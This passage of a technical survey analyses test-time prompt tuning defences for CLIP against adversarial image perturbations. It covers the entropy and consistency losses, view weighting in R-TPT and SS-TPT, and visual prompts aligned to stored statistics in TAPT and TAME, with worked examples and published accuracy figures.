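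Experiments on unattacked images support the claim that the consistency term does little there. Zhang and colleagues adapted all the weights of a robust vision transformer, using either marginal entropy or pointwise entropy. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, error fell from 52.3% to 43.8% with marginal entropy and 44.2% with pointwise entropy. On ImageNet-A, it fell from 73.9% to 69.8% and 69.7%, respectively. They also tried the cross-entropy between pairs of views, but this can't isolate the effect of consistency. They describe it as rewarding consistency but not confidence, yet cross-entropy is entropy plus a KL divergence, so it rewards both.

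The claim about attacked images has no such direct test. Sheng and colleagues report a version of R-TPT that minimises entropy but predicts from the original image alone. With ResNet-50, it averages 55.2% clean and 3.6% robust accuracy on the eight smaller datasets, and 47.2% and 0.7% on ImageNet and its variants. All four figures are identical to TPT's. Either this version is TPT, with marginal entropy, or changing the loss made no difference to these averages. A proper comparison would test each loss with the same method of combining views, because a small prompt update rarely corrects a prediction made from the attacked image alone.

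### Restoring consistency with a better reference

Kim and Um argue that consistency is useful if the views are pulled towards a trustworthy reference, so SS-TPT brings the KL term back with a different target. For each selected view, the target is a weighted average of the predictions of the other views:

$$\hat{p}^{(-i)} = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\, p^j}{\sum_{j\neq i} w_j}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(p^i) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^i \,\|\, \hat{p}^{(-i)}\right)\right].$$

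The weight $w_j$ is larger for views whose predictions stay stable under slight alterations and whose image features lie close to those of other views. Leaving out view $i$ stops it from serving as its own reference, which matters when only three views are selected. The loss equals R-TPT's when $\lambda$ is 0, and TPT's marginal entropy when $\lambda$ is 1 and the reference is the plain average of all selected views.

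SS-TPT runs in this order:

1. Make the views and select the three with the lowest entropy for tuning.
2. Compute each view's image feature and its prediction with the starting prompt.
3. Make a slightly altered copy of each view, score the view's quality and turn the scores into weights.
4. Form the leave-one-out reference for each selected view.
5. Take one gradient step on the prompt.
6. Classify all the views again with the new prompt and average the predictions using the weights from step 3.

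In the worked example, suppose the original gets a weight of 0.02 and each augmented view gets 0.49. The correct class then has a probability of 65% in the reference for the original, 58% in the reference for the first augmented view and 67% in the reference for the second. It is the most probable class in all three, whereas TPT's plain average gave it only 44%.

This doesn't guarantee that the update goes in the right direction. The weights apply inside each reference, but the loss counts the three selected views equally. The original view's divergence from its reference is 0.94, against 0.03 and 0.01 for the other two, so it accounts for almost the whole consistency term. The update can reduce this divergence by moving the original towards the augmented views, or by moving the augmented views, and so the reference, towards the original. The second is easier because the original hardly responds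 to a small step.

The result depends on whether the gradient step treats the references as constants. If it does, with $\lambda = 1$, a shift of 0.5 towards the correct class lowers the example's total loss from 0.788 to 0.749, and a shift towards the wrong class raises it to 0.832. If the references move with the prompt, the same shifts give 0.836 and 0.725, so the update moves towards the wrong class. Kim and Um's pseudocode computes the references just before the gradient step but doesn't show whether they are held constant. Using the weights in the outer average as well would reduce the problem, because the original would then count for about 2% of the loss instead of a third.

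The term seems to help in practice. Kim and Um varied $\lambda$ on Caltech101 and found the highest robust accuracy at $\lambda = 1$, with similar results around that value and lower accuracy as $\lambda$ decreased. They attribute the decrease to corrupted views gaining influence as the guidance weakens. Removing the term from the full method lowered average robust accuracy over ten datasets from 46.8% to 45.5%. This supports using SS-TPT's loss rather than R-TPT's when everything else is the same, though the gain is small and the sweep covers only one dataset.

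The optimiser may partly explain why the exact value of $\lambda$ matters little. Adam-type optimisers scale each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. These methods restart the optimiser for every image and take only one step, so almost nothing but the sign of each entry remains, as Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out. Each of the roughly two thousand prompt values then moves by about the learning rate of 0.005, whether its gradient is large or small. A small change in $\lambda$ affects the update only where it changes the sign of an entry.

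### When most views are wrong

The case for pointwise entropy depends on the augmented views being right more often than wrong. If the first augmented view in the example gave the correct class 30% instead of 70%, it would pull towards the wrong class with the same strength, 0.18. It and the original would together pull towards the wrong class with a strength of about 0.25, against 0.10 towards the correct class from the one view that is right. Minimising pointwise entropy would then make the model more confident in the wrong class.

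*CAMA* (2026) proves a stronger result for a batch in which every prediction ranks the same class $k$ first. The proof applies equally to the views of one image. The highest probability in any distribution is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is its entropy, and averaging over the batch gives

$$\bar{p}_k \ge \exp(-\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}).$$

If all the views favour the same wrong class and their mean entropy falls to 0.1, that class has at least 90% of the average prediction. *CAMA* also shows that lowering a prediction's entropy directly through its logits widens the lead of its top class. Making a view more confident therefore can't correct its prediction. The view's top class can change only because all the views share one prompt, and lowering the other views' entropy moves that prompt in a different direction.

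Such cases are probably common at larger perturbation budgets. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16 at 4/255, plain averaging of the views scored 35.2% under attack over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, while undefended CLIP scored 66.7% on clean images. So under attack, the averaged views give the wrong answer for roughly half of the images that CLIP can normally classify. This estimate is based on all 64 views, and the few used for tuning may be more or less accurate.

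Confidence is also a poor guide to which views are right on the images where knowing this matters most. Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at images where the average prediction was wrong but at least one view was right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors in their tests on images without attacks. Across all images, a randomly chosen correct view had lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one 79% of the time for the vision transformer and 74% for ResNet-50. On these errors, the rate was 50% for both models, which is chance. Entropy doesn't measure whether the favoured class is plausible. An attack that makes CLIP confidently wrong should make confidence an even worse guide.

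SS-TPT's weights can help if the wrong views are unstable or scattered, but not if they agree with each other. Kim and Um acknowledge that corrupted views could cluster and receive high scores. The reference would then also favour the wrong class, and the consistency term would pull any correct view towards it. Kim and Um call such cases rare but don't measure how often they occur. All three losses depend on the views containing enough correct evidence before the update begins.

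### What a text prompt can't change

Even with a loss that always pushes in the right direction, updating the prompt only moves the boundaries between classes. The image feature stays where the attack put it. In the worked example, correcting the attacked original would require a logit shift of 3.9. The shift of 0.5 used in the table, even in the right direction, leaves the original with only a 3.3% probability for the correct class, but it raises the average prediction from 44.0% to 51.3%, which is enough to correct it. A better loss can therefore help a defence that predicts from several views, but it makes little difference to TPT, which predicts from the original alone.

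The text prompt also has to work for every class and every view. If the original and augmented views have very different features, a prompt change that helps one may do nothing for the other. If their features are similar, the change can't correct one view without affecting the rest.

Tuning a different part of CLIP could move the image feature, but this hasn't helped much with these losses. Sheng and colleagues compared several sets of parameters to tune in R-TPT on the texture dataset, and tuning the text prompt gave the best clean and robust accuracy. Kim and Um found that SS-TPT's robust accuracy on Caltech101 varied only slightly when they tuned visual prompts or the encoders. Even when the feature can move, these losses don't indicate where it should go. Entropy and consistency depend only on the predictions, so an image feature in the wrong place can satisfy both.

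## Tuning visual prompts against stored reference statistics

TAPT (Wang et al., CVPR 2025) adds a target for the image features, using statistics collected from ImageNet beforehand. For each test image, it tunes a visual prompt (extra inputs to the image encoder) to bring the image's features closer to those statistics. The same group later developed TAME, which replaces TAPT's single prompt with a mixture of several. Both methods need training on labelled data before deployment.

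### How visual prompts move the image feature

A visual prompt $P_v$ adds a few tokens with tunable values to the image encoder's whole-image token, written CLS, and its patch tokens $e_1, \dots, e_M$:

$$\{\text{CLS}, e_1, e_2, \dots, e_M, P_v\}.$$

In each layer, attention mixes information between the tokens, so the CLS token receives information from the visual prompt. CLIP computes the image feature from the CLS token, which means that changing the visual prompt changes the image feature, while changing a text prompt changes only the class features.

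This makes a large difference to prompts trained before deployment. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposed APT, which trains a text prompt while both encoders stay frozen, and Wang and colleagues extended it to visual prompts as a baseline for TAPT. *TAME* compares the two kinds of prompt on ViT-B/16, with the prompts trained on ImageNet and accuracy averaged over 11 datasets at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The text prompt scored 2.0% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack, no better than undefended CLIP's 4.5% and 0.1%. The visual prompt scored 20.8% and 16.3%.

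Wang and colleagues tested three designs for TAPT:

- **Visual only:** the text stays handwritten, for example "a photo of a [class], a type of pet".
- **Joint:** the text tokens are tunable, and a learned projection turns them into the visual tokens.
- **Independent:** the text and visual tokens are separate parameters.

TAPT's comparison with stored statistics involves only the image encoder. In the independent design, this comparison therefore tunes only the visual tokens, and only the entropy loss tunes the text tokens. In the joint design, the comparison also affects the text tokens through the projection, so one set of parameters has to suit both encoders.

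The default is two visual tokens at each of the first nine layers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 1.4% with no prompted layers, 43.3% with three, and 49.9% with nine. Using four tokens per layer raised it to 53.4%, but using eight lowered it to 48.1%.

### TAPT step by step

The preparation takes place once, on ImageNet:

1. Train a prompt on labelled images under attack, using the adversarial prompt tuning objective. TAPT starts from this prompt for every test image.
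2. Train a second prompt on labelled images without attacks.
3. Pass ImageNet through the image encoder with each prompt, and store the mean and variance of the embeddings at every layer. The first prompt gives the "adversarial" statistics and the second gives the "clean" ones.

The remaining steps run for each test image:

4. Make 64 views by random cropping and flipping and, as in TPT, keep the most confident tenth.
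5. Compute the marginal entropy of their predictions, and the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of their embeddings at each layer $l$.
6. Take one AdamW step on the prompt, with a learning rate of 0.0005, to reduce the combined loss.
7. Classify the image with the tuned prompt, then reset the prompt.

Wang and colleagues do not describe averaging the views in the last step, so TAPT presumably classifies the original view, as TPT does. If so, the tuned prompt has to correct CLIP's prediction for the attacked image itself.

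The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAPT}} = H(\bar{p}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{r} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\|\mu_l - \mu_{r,l}\|_1 + \|\sigma_l^2 - \sigma_{r,l}^2\|_1\right), \qquad r \in \{\text{adv}, \text{clean}\}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences over all coordinates. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They say that using only the clean statistics ($\alpha = 0$) may reduce robustness, while using only the adversarial statistics ($\alpha = 1$) may reduce clean accuracy.

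With the default $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss pulls a coordinate back if it lies outside the range between the two references and leaves it alone otherwise. Suppose one coordinate has a clean mean of 0.2 and an adversarial mean of 0.6. Every value from 0.2 to 0.6 then gives the same loss, 0.2, so the coordinate is not pulled to the midpoint, while a value of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.5. The minimum is at the clean value if $\alpha$ is slightly below 0.5 and at the adversarial value if it is slightly above. The pull between the two references is weak when $\alpha$ is near 0.5 and grows as $\alpha$ approaches 0 or 1. Neither the TAPT nor the TAME experiments compare different values of $\alpha$.

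The adversarial statistics are a reference for robust features, not for the features of images that fool CLIP. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes them as coming from adversarially perturbed images. In describing the method, Wang and colleagues say that they use the adversarially trained prompt for these statistics, but not whether they also attack the images.

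TAPT takes the idea of stored statistics from PromptAlign, a test-time method for images unlike CLIP's training data. According to *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025), PromptAlign computes the mean and variance of CLIP's image tokens on a subset of ImageNet, then aligns each test image's token statistics with these values. TAPT adds the second, adversarial set of statistics.

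*PromptSync* (2024) objects that using a single mean and variance for all of ImageNet ignores the differences between classes. The same objection applies to TAPT, whose reference mean averages over images from a thousand classes, while its test mean comes from about six versions of one image. If the two means matched perfectly in the final layer, the average feature would no longer indicate what the image shows. The variances differ too, since crops of one image should vary less than unrelated images do. Driving the alignment loss to zero would therefore be harmful, but alignment can still help if a small step undoes part of the attack's shift before it removes much of the content.

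### How much TAPT improves on trained prompts

Wang and colleagues tested TAPT against 100-step PGD, AutoAttack and DI²-FGSM on ImageNet and ten other datasets. They assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and perturbs the image before inference. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack on ViT-B/16 at a budget of 1/255, with gains in percentage points. Values in the TAPT column are the trained prompt's accuracy plus the published gain.

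| Prompt design | Trained prompt, attacked | TAPT, attacked | Gain under attack | Gain on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 16.3% | 48.9% | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| Joint | 15.6% | 41.5% | 25.9 | 0.8 |
| Independent | 17.2% | 53.8% | 36.6 | 10.4 |

On ViT-B/32, the gains under AutoAttack were 34.1, 31.4 and 38.0 points in the same order. The independent design also did better under PGD, averaging 48.1% on ViT-B/16 compared with 22.7% for the trained prompt. Oddly, TAPT scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which may mean the attacks did not fully target the defence.

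Wang and colleagues conclude that including text prompts generally improves robustness. The averages support this only for the independent design, since the visual-only design beats the joint one by 7.4 points. They found that the joint design raised robustness on ImageNet more effectively than the others but transferred less well. They suggest that the interaction between its text and visual prompts is hard to optimise. The most extreme case was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where TAPT scored 48.3% on clean images with independent prompts and 41.0% with visual prompts, but only 16.7% with joint prompts.

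TAPT's gains on clean images are relative to prompts whose adversarial training had already lowered accuracy on some tasks. With independent prompts, the trained prompt scored 17.2% on EuroSAT without TAPT, and TAPT's improvement there contributes about three points of the 10.4-point average gain. On ImageNet, the training dataset, TAPT raised clean accuracy only from 63.8% to 65.8%.

Most of the benefit comes from the first test-time step. Wang and colleagues compared 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps under PGD, where 0 leaves the trained prompt unchanged. The first step raised accuracy substantially throughout. Further steps soon stopped helping on EuroSAT but continued to improve accuracy on ImageNet and textures. The first step changes each prompt value by only about 0.0005, a tenth of TPT's step, but the changed tokens enter at nine layers, so their effects on the image feature can accumulate. Robust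 accuracy fell as the perturbation budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, though TAPT still helped on every dataset.

Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the loss on ImageNet. Their figures match the ViT-B/32 results for independent prompts under PGD:

| Loss used at test time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (trained prompt) | 21.2% |
| Alignment only | 28.7% |
| Entropy only | 38.3% |
| Both | 48.2% |

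Alignment with the stored statistics adds 7.6 points to the trained prompt, and about 10 when the entropy loss is already in use. It helps less than the entropy loss does.

The large gain from entropy alone is surprising, because the same loss gave TPT almost no robustness. Unlike TPT, TAPT can move the image feature, and it starts from an adversarially trained prompt, which may leave the attacked image closer to its correct class. The adversarial training may matter more, since Kim and Um saw little benefit from tuning visual prompts in SS-TPT, which has no such training.

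A text prompt can also reach similar robust accuracy without stored statistics. *TAME* reports that on ViT-B/16, R-TPT averaged 48.9% under PGD and 51.4% under AutoAttack, while TAPT with independent prompts averaged 48.1% and 53.8%. More than half of TAPT's lead under AutoAttack comes from EuroSAT, where it scored 44.4% and R-TPT scored 30.2%. R-TPT needs no labelled data, but it predicts from many views, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the visual prompt.

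### The labelled training behind TAPT

TAPT, which Wang and colleagues call unsupervised, needs no labels at test time, but training its two prompts beforehand requires ImageNet's labels. They trained the starting prompt for 100 epochs. The trained prompts in the comparison used 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in total, and TAPT's starting prompt may have used the same number.

According to its algorithm and settings, TAPT takes both its statistics and its starting prompt from ImageNet, although Wang and colleagues write, in comparing it with these prompts, that only the statistics come from there. TAPT's ImageNet results therefore aren't zero-shot in the usual sense, but the other ten datasets still test whether it transfers to tasks without labels. Users need no labels for a new task, but they have to obtain or train the prompts and statistics for each version of CLIP.

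It is unclear how well TAPT would work without this preparation, because every ablation starts from the trained prompt and none starts from "a photo of a" and random visual tokens. Results for TAME, which also starts from prompts adversarially trained on ImageNet, suggest that the preparation matters more on a larger model. On ViT-B/16 under PGD, TAME's trained prompts averaged 25.7% and the test-time step added 25.9 points. On ViT-L/14, the trained prompts averaged 53.8% and the step added 6.0 points.

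### TAME: several prompts and a router

TAME (May 2026) keeps several complete prompts, called experts, and combines them differently for each image. *TAME* argues that one prompt has too little capacity to correct the varied distortions that different attacks cause. The default is five experts, each with its own visual and text tokens.

A small network called the router chooses the combination. It reads the image's tokens and gives each expert a score $G_{t,e}$ at each token $t$. A softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the router averages these over the $T$ tokens:

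$$\pi_e(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\exp(G_{t,e}(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{E}\exp(G_{t,j}(x))}, \qquad \tilde{P}(x) = \sum_{e=1}^{E}\pi_e(x)\,P^e .$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $P^e$ is one expert's prompt, and $\tilde{P}$ is the prompt that goes into CLIP. The weights add up to 1. The test-time step changes both the experts and the router, using TAPT's loss with two extra terms:

$$\text{balance} = \operatorname{mean}_{e}\,(\bar{\pi}_e - 1/E)^2, \qquad \text{diversity} = \operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\,\max\left(0,\, \cos(P^i, P^j)\right).$$

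The balance term uses each expert's average weight over the selected views, $\bar{\pi}_e$, to discourage the router from relying on a single expert. With five experts, it is zero when they all have equal weight and 0.16 when one has all the weight. A drawback is that it also discourages the router from strongly favouring the expert that suits a particular image. The diversity term penalises experts that point in similar directions, since near-identical experts would add nothing to the mixture.

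These terms may have little effect at test time. TAME multiplies them by $\gamma(t) = \min(1, t/T_{\text{warm}})$, which rises over the first $T_{\text{warm}}$ steps, but it recommends taking only one step. For that step, the multiplier is 0 if $t$ starts at 0, or $1/T_{\text{warm}}$ if $t$ starts at 1, which is still small unless the warm-up is very short. The ablations keep both terms in every version, so they don't measure what the terms contribute.

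The five experts also add less capacity than it might seem, because the mixture for any one image is a single prompt of the usual size. If the main loss dominates and the router gives the experts the same weights for every view, AdamW's single step moves corresponding values in the five experts in the same direction, each by about the learning rate. Because the weights sum to 1, the mixture then moves about as far as a single prompt would. Any advantage would have to come from a better starting prompt for that image or from the change to the router.

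### What the experts add

On ImageNet, TAME's robust accuracy was 51.2% with one expert, 60.6% with three, 61.7% with five, 59.0% with seven and 59.7% with nine. The single-expert result is close to TAPT's 49.9%, so most of TAME's lead seems to come from having several experts. Enlarging TAPT's one prompt raised accuracy less, to 53.4% with longer prompts and 52.9% with prompts at twelve layers.

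The gain is much smaller on the other datasets. The next table compares the two methods with independent prompts at a budget of 1/255. The averages for the ten other datasets are calculated from the published results.

| Model and attack | ImageNet, TAPT | ImageNet, TAME | Other ten, TAPT | Other ten, TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 50.0% | 61.7% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | 55.1% | 60.8% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
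| ViT-B/32, PGD | 48.2% | 57.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B/32, AutoAttack | 49.7% | 54.0% | 48.9% | 48.6% |

Under AutoAttack, TAME's higher overall average comes entirely from ImageNet, the dataset that supplied its labels and reference statistics. The experts may have specialised in ImageNet's classes instead of in kinds of distortion. On the other datasets, TAME's gains and losses partly cancel out. On ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack, it beats TAPT by 8.3 points on pets and 5.5 on cars, but trails it by 7.6 on EuroSAT and 4.8 on flowers. TAME also uses 256 views instead of 64, so it tunes on about 25 views where TAPT uses six, which may explain part of any difference.

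Without the test-time step, the mixture is not reliably more robust than one trained prompt. On ViT-B/16, it averaged 25.7% under PGD, compared with 22.7% for the single prompt, but only 10.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 17.2%. On ViT-B/32, it scored 5.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 11.0% for the single prompt.

The mixture seems to help on clean images. With independent prompts on ViT-B/16, TAME scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 90.0% on pets, while TAPT scored 65.8% and 82.5%. Most of this advantage was present before the test-time step, which raised the mixture's average clean accuracy only from 63.0% to 63.4%.

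TAME's ablation of the loss gives almost the opposite result to TAPT's. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 25.3% with neither loss, 30.5% with entropy alone, 57.6% with alignment alone and 61.7% with both. The 25.3% matches TAME's ViT-B/32 results and the 61.7% matches its ViT-B/16 results, so the table may mix two models. If the alignment-only figure also came from ViT-B/32, it would be slightly above the full method's 57.0% on that model, and the entropy loss would have added nothing. Whichever model produced it, alignment contributes far more here than in TAPT. Part of the reason could be that more selected views give steadier estimates of the mean and variance, but no experiment tests this.

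Aligning only layers 2 to 4 works as well as aligning every layer, with robust accuracy on ImageNet of 61.7% and 61.1% respectively. Aligning only layers 10 to 12 gave 59.3%. These differences are small, but they fit the objection in *PromptSync*, because later layers usually carry more information about the class, and pulling them towards an average over all classes should do more damage.

TAME is still seriously weakened by larger perturbations. With one step on ViT-B/16, its average robust accuracy falls from 51.6% at a budget of 1/255 to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Four steps raise these figures to 53.1%, 45.1% and 28.8%. The adversarial training may explain part of the fall, because the settings for the trained prompts specify two PGD steps of 1/255 each. These can move a pixel value by at most 2/255 from where the attack starts, so prompts trained this way would have had little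 or no exposure to perturbations of 4/255.

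## Combining the views into one prediction, and what prompt tuning adds

TAPT and TAME are designed to repair the image feature that the attack displaced. R-TPT, A-TPT and SS-TPT leave that feature unchanged and predict from many views of the image, so that the attacked original has little influence on the prediction. They also tune the prompt first, so it is hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from the tuning. Plain averaging over the views is a useful baseline because it involves no tuning.

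### Averaging probabilities, logits or votes

Plain averaging classifies each of the $n$ views with the handwritten prompt and takes the mean of the predictions:

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(c \mid x_i).$$

Plain averaging limits how much any one view can affect the prediction. In a batch of 64 views, the attacked original has a weight of 1/64, or 1.6%, however confident CLIP is in the wrong class. Removing it would change each class's average probability by at most 1.6 percentage points. When plain averaging over 64 views fails, the cause is usually that CLIP misclassifies many of the crops or is undecided about them.

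The limit disappears if a defence averages logits instead of probabilities. In the earlier two-class example, the attacked original gives the correct class 2% and two augmented views give it 70% and 60%. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct class 44.0%, while averaging the logits gives it 29.3%. If the attack makes CLIP 99.99% confident in the wrong class on the original, the first figure falls only to 43.3%, but the second falls to 6.6%. Averaging the views' normalised image features has the same weakness. It selects the same class as averaging logits, because CLIP's logits are cosine similarities divided by a constant.

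*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces Zero, which keeps the most confident views and sets the softmax temperature to zero, so that each view casts one vote for its top class. In the example, the correct class would win by two votes to one. Zero needs no gradient step, yet matches or beats earlier methods on the usual test-time adaptation benchmarks. Once the views have been chosen, an attacker gains nothing by making one of them extremely confident, though Zero's confidence filter would still tend to select the attacked original. Voting also discards useful information, since a crop that barely favours one class counts as much as one that shows the object clearly.

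### MTA: finding a dense group of views

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, ask whether prompt tuning is needed. Their method, MTA, uses only the views' image features. It looks for a mode, a point with many features close to it, and classifies that point. MTA uses a mode rather than the mean because the mean would give crops that missed the object as much influence as good ones.

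Each view $i$ has an inlierness score $y_i$, which measures how well it fits with the other views. The scores sum to 1. MTA alternates between updating the scores and updating the mode $m$ until both settle:

$$y_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{K_i(m) + \lambda\sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j}{\lambda_y}\right), \qquad m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i y_i K_i(m) f_i}{\sum_i y_i K_i(m)}, \qquad K_i(m) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|f_i - m\|^2}{h_i^2}\right).$$

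The kernel $K_i(m)$ is large when the feature $f_i$ is close to the mode. The affinity $a_{ij}$ is the dot product of the predicted probabilities for views $i$ and $j$, so it is large when both assign high probability to the same class. A view scores highly if it is close to the mode or if its prediction agrees with those of other high-scoring views. Zanella and Ben Ayed set $\lambda$ to 4 and $\lambda_y$ to 0.2 for every dataset.

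On images without attacks, this works as well as tuning a prompt. Over 15 datasets with ViT-B/16, MTA averaged 64.1% accuracy, and TPT's published results average about 64.0%. CLIP alone averaged 62.1%, and a version of MTA that scores all views equally averaged 59.9%. When Zanella and Ben Ayed added each method to CoOp prompts, which are trained on labelled images for particular tasks, MTA improved accuracy while TPT generally reduced it.

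Under attack, MTA does worse than plain averaging. The next table gives averages over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, calculated from the individual results of Sheng and colleagues.

| Model and budget | Plain averaging, clean | Plain averaging, attacked | MTA, clean | MTA, attacked | R-TPT, clean | R-TPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 55.5% | 44.8% | 59.3% | 32.4% | 58.9% | 49.9% |
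| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 63.4% | 35.2% | 67.7% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 43.7% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 71.6% | 46.7% | 74.3% | 44.4% | 73.6% | 54.3% |

A likely reason is that MTA starts its search at the original image's feature. Zanella and Ben Ayed expect good views to lie close to the original, which makes sense for a clean image but not for an attacked one. At the start, the original has the highest possible kernel value. If that value is 1, dividing it by $\lambda_y = 0.2$ multiplies the original's score by $e^5$, or about 148, relative to a view whose kernel value is close to zero. The affinities can outweigh this advantage, and must often do so, since MTA is far more robust than undefended CLIP.

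Two other parts of the design may help the attacker. The width $h_i$ of each view's kernel depends on the distance to its nearest neighbours, so an isolated view gets a wide kernel and still counts as fairly close to the mode after the mode has moved away. Affinities are also higher between confident views. Two views that give the same wrong class 98% probability have an affinity of 0.96, while two that give the correct class 30% and spread the rest evenly over 99 other classes have an affinity of only about 0.09. A few crops that are still assigned the attacker's class can therefore reinforce each other more strongly than the same number of less confident correct crops. Starting the search from the mean of the augmented views would be an easy way to test how much the starting point matters.

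### R-TPT's reliability weights

R-TPT also favours views with close neighbours, but it doesn't search for a mode, and it treats the original like any other view. For each view, it finds the $K$ other views with the most similar image features and averages their cosine similarities:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad r_i = \operatorname{mean}_{j\in N(i)}\,\cos(f_i, f_j).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of $K$ neighbours, $r_i$ is the reliability of view $i$, and the weights $w_i$ multiply the views' predictions after the prompt update. The idea is that an attacked original and a crop that shows only background both lie far from the other views.

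Sheng and colleagues plot these weights for an attacked ImageNet image, and the original's weight is close to zero. The printed formula can't produce this. If the original has a reliability of 0.5 and every augmented view has 0.9, their weights differ by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49. In a batch of 64 views, the original's weight falls only from 1.56% under plain averaging to 1.05%. The largest possible gap, between cosines of −1 and 1, gives a factor of only 7.4.

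The implementation probably divides the reliabilities by a small temperature that the paper leaves out. With a temperature of 0.1, the same reliabilities would give weights that differ by a factor of 55, and the original image's weight would fall to 0.03%. Anyone reimplementing R-TPT would need to check the released code for this temperature, because the printed rule differs only slightly from plain averaging.

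The paper's account of $K$ has a similar problem. When $K$ equals the number of views, the formula still gives outliers less weight, because their average similarity to the other views is lower. The weights are therefore not all equal and the method does not reduce to plain averaging, contrary to what Sheng and colleagues write. In practice the choice of $K$ seems to matter little, since accuracy on textures was stable for values from 10 to 30.

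The original image makes up only 1.6% of a plain average over 64 views, so giving it zero weight would not account for the full effect of weighting. Most of the benefit probably comes from reducing the influence of poor crops, including those on which the attack still works.

### SS-TPT's stability and suitability weights

Kim and Um score each view in two ways. Stability measures how little CLIP's prediction changes when the view is slightly altered. Suitability measures how close the view's image feature is to those of the other views:

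$$S_i^{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{JS}(p^i, \tilde{p}^i) + \eta}, \qquad S_i^{\text{suit}} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}\,(2 - 2\cos(f_i,f_j)) + \eta}.$$

Here $\tilde{p}^i$ is the prediction for the altered copy, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It compares each of the two predictions with their midpoint $q$:

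$$\mathrm{JS}(p,\tilde{p}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,q), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+\tilde{p}).$$

SS-TPT rescales each score so that the worst view in the batch gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then mixes the rescaled scores and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.25:

$$Z_i = 0.4\,\bar{S}_i^{\text{suit}} + 0.6\,\bar{S}_i^{\text{stab}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i/0.25)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j/0.25)}.$$

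Because $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible ratio between two weights is $e^4$, or about 55. With the default of 16 views, an original image that scores 0 gets 0.1% of the weight if the other 15 views all score 1, and 0.9% if they all score 0.5.

The two-class example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the features of the two augmented views have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the original. A slight alteration raises the original's probability for the correct class from 2% to 60%, because it disrupts the perturbation, but lowers the augmented views' probabilities only from 70% to 65% and from 60% to 50%. The Jensen-Shannon divergences between the predictions before and after the alteration are 0.234 for the original and 0.0014 and 0.0051 for the augmented views. After rescaling, the stability scores are 0, 1 and 0.28, in the same order, and the suitability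 scores are 0, 1 and 1. The table leaves out the prompt update and uses one neighbour for R-TPT.

| Rule | Weight of the attacked original | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| R-TPT, as printed | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| R-TPT, with a temperature of 0.1 | 0.9% | 64.4% |
| SS-TPT | 1.5% | 67.5% |

R-TPT's printed rule still gives the wrong answer here, while the other two weighted rules correct it. SS-TPT gives the first augmented view 84% of the weight and the second only 15%, even though the second view's divergence of 0.0051 is also very small. Stability is the inverse of divergence, so one exceptionally stable view lowers the rescaled scores of the others. The rescaling also always gives some view a score of 0, even if all the views are equally good.

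Kim and Um averaged the scores over 500 random images from each of three datasets, and the results broadly fit the intended behaviour. On clean ImageNet photographs, the original image scored higher than its augmented views, and under attack its score fell to nearly zero. A rule that always favours the original can't adapt in this way. *USE*, a test-time tuning method published at ICML 2026, emphasises the original over its views to get more reliable predictions to learn from. This emphasis is adaptive, but to be useful on an attacked image it would have to shift to the views.

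Several details of the scoring matter less than the decision to weight the views. On Caltech101, replacing the inverse distance in the suitability score with the mean cosine similarity lowered robust accuracy from 81.0% to 80.6%, about ten images. Both versions rank the views identically, because the features are normalised first and the mean distance is therefore exactly 2 minus twice the mean similarity. Only the spacing between scores differs, though Kim and Um attribute the drop to inverse distance capturing the density of nearby views, which they say mean similarity does not. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a symmetric KL divergence gave 80.8%. Standardising the scores by their mean and standard deviation, instead of rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, lowered robust accuracy more, to 78.9%.

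### When the wrong views agree

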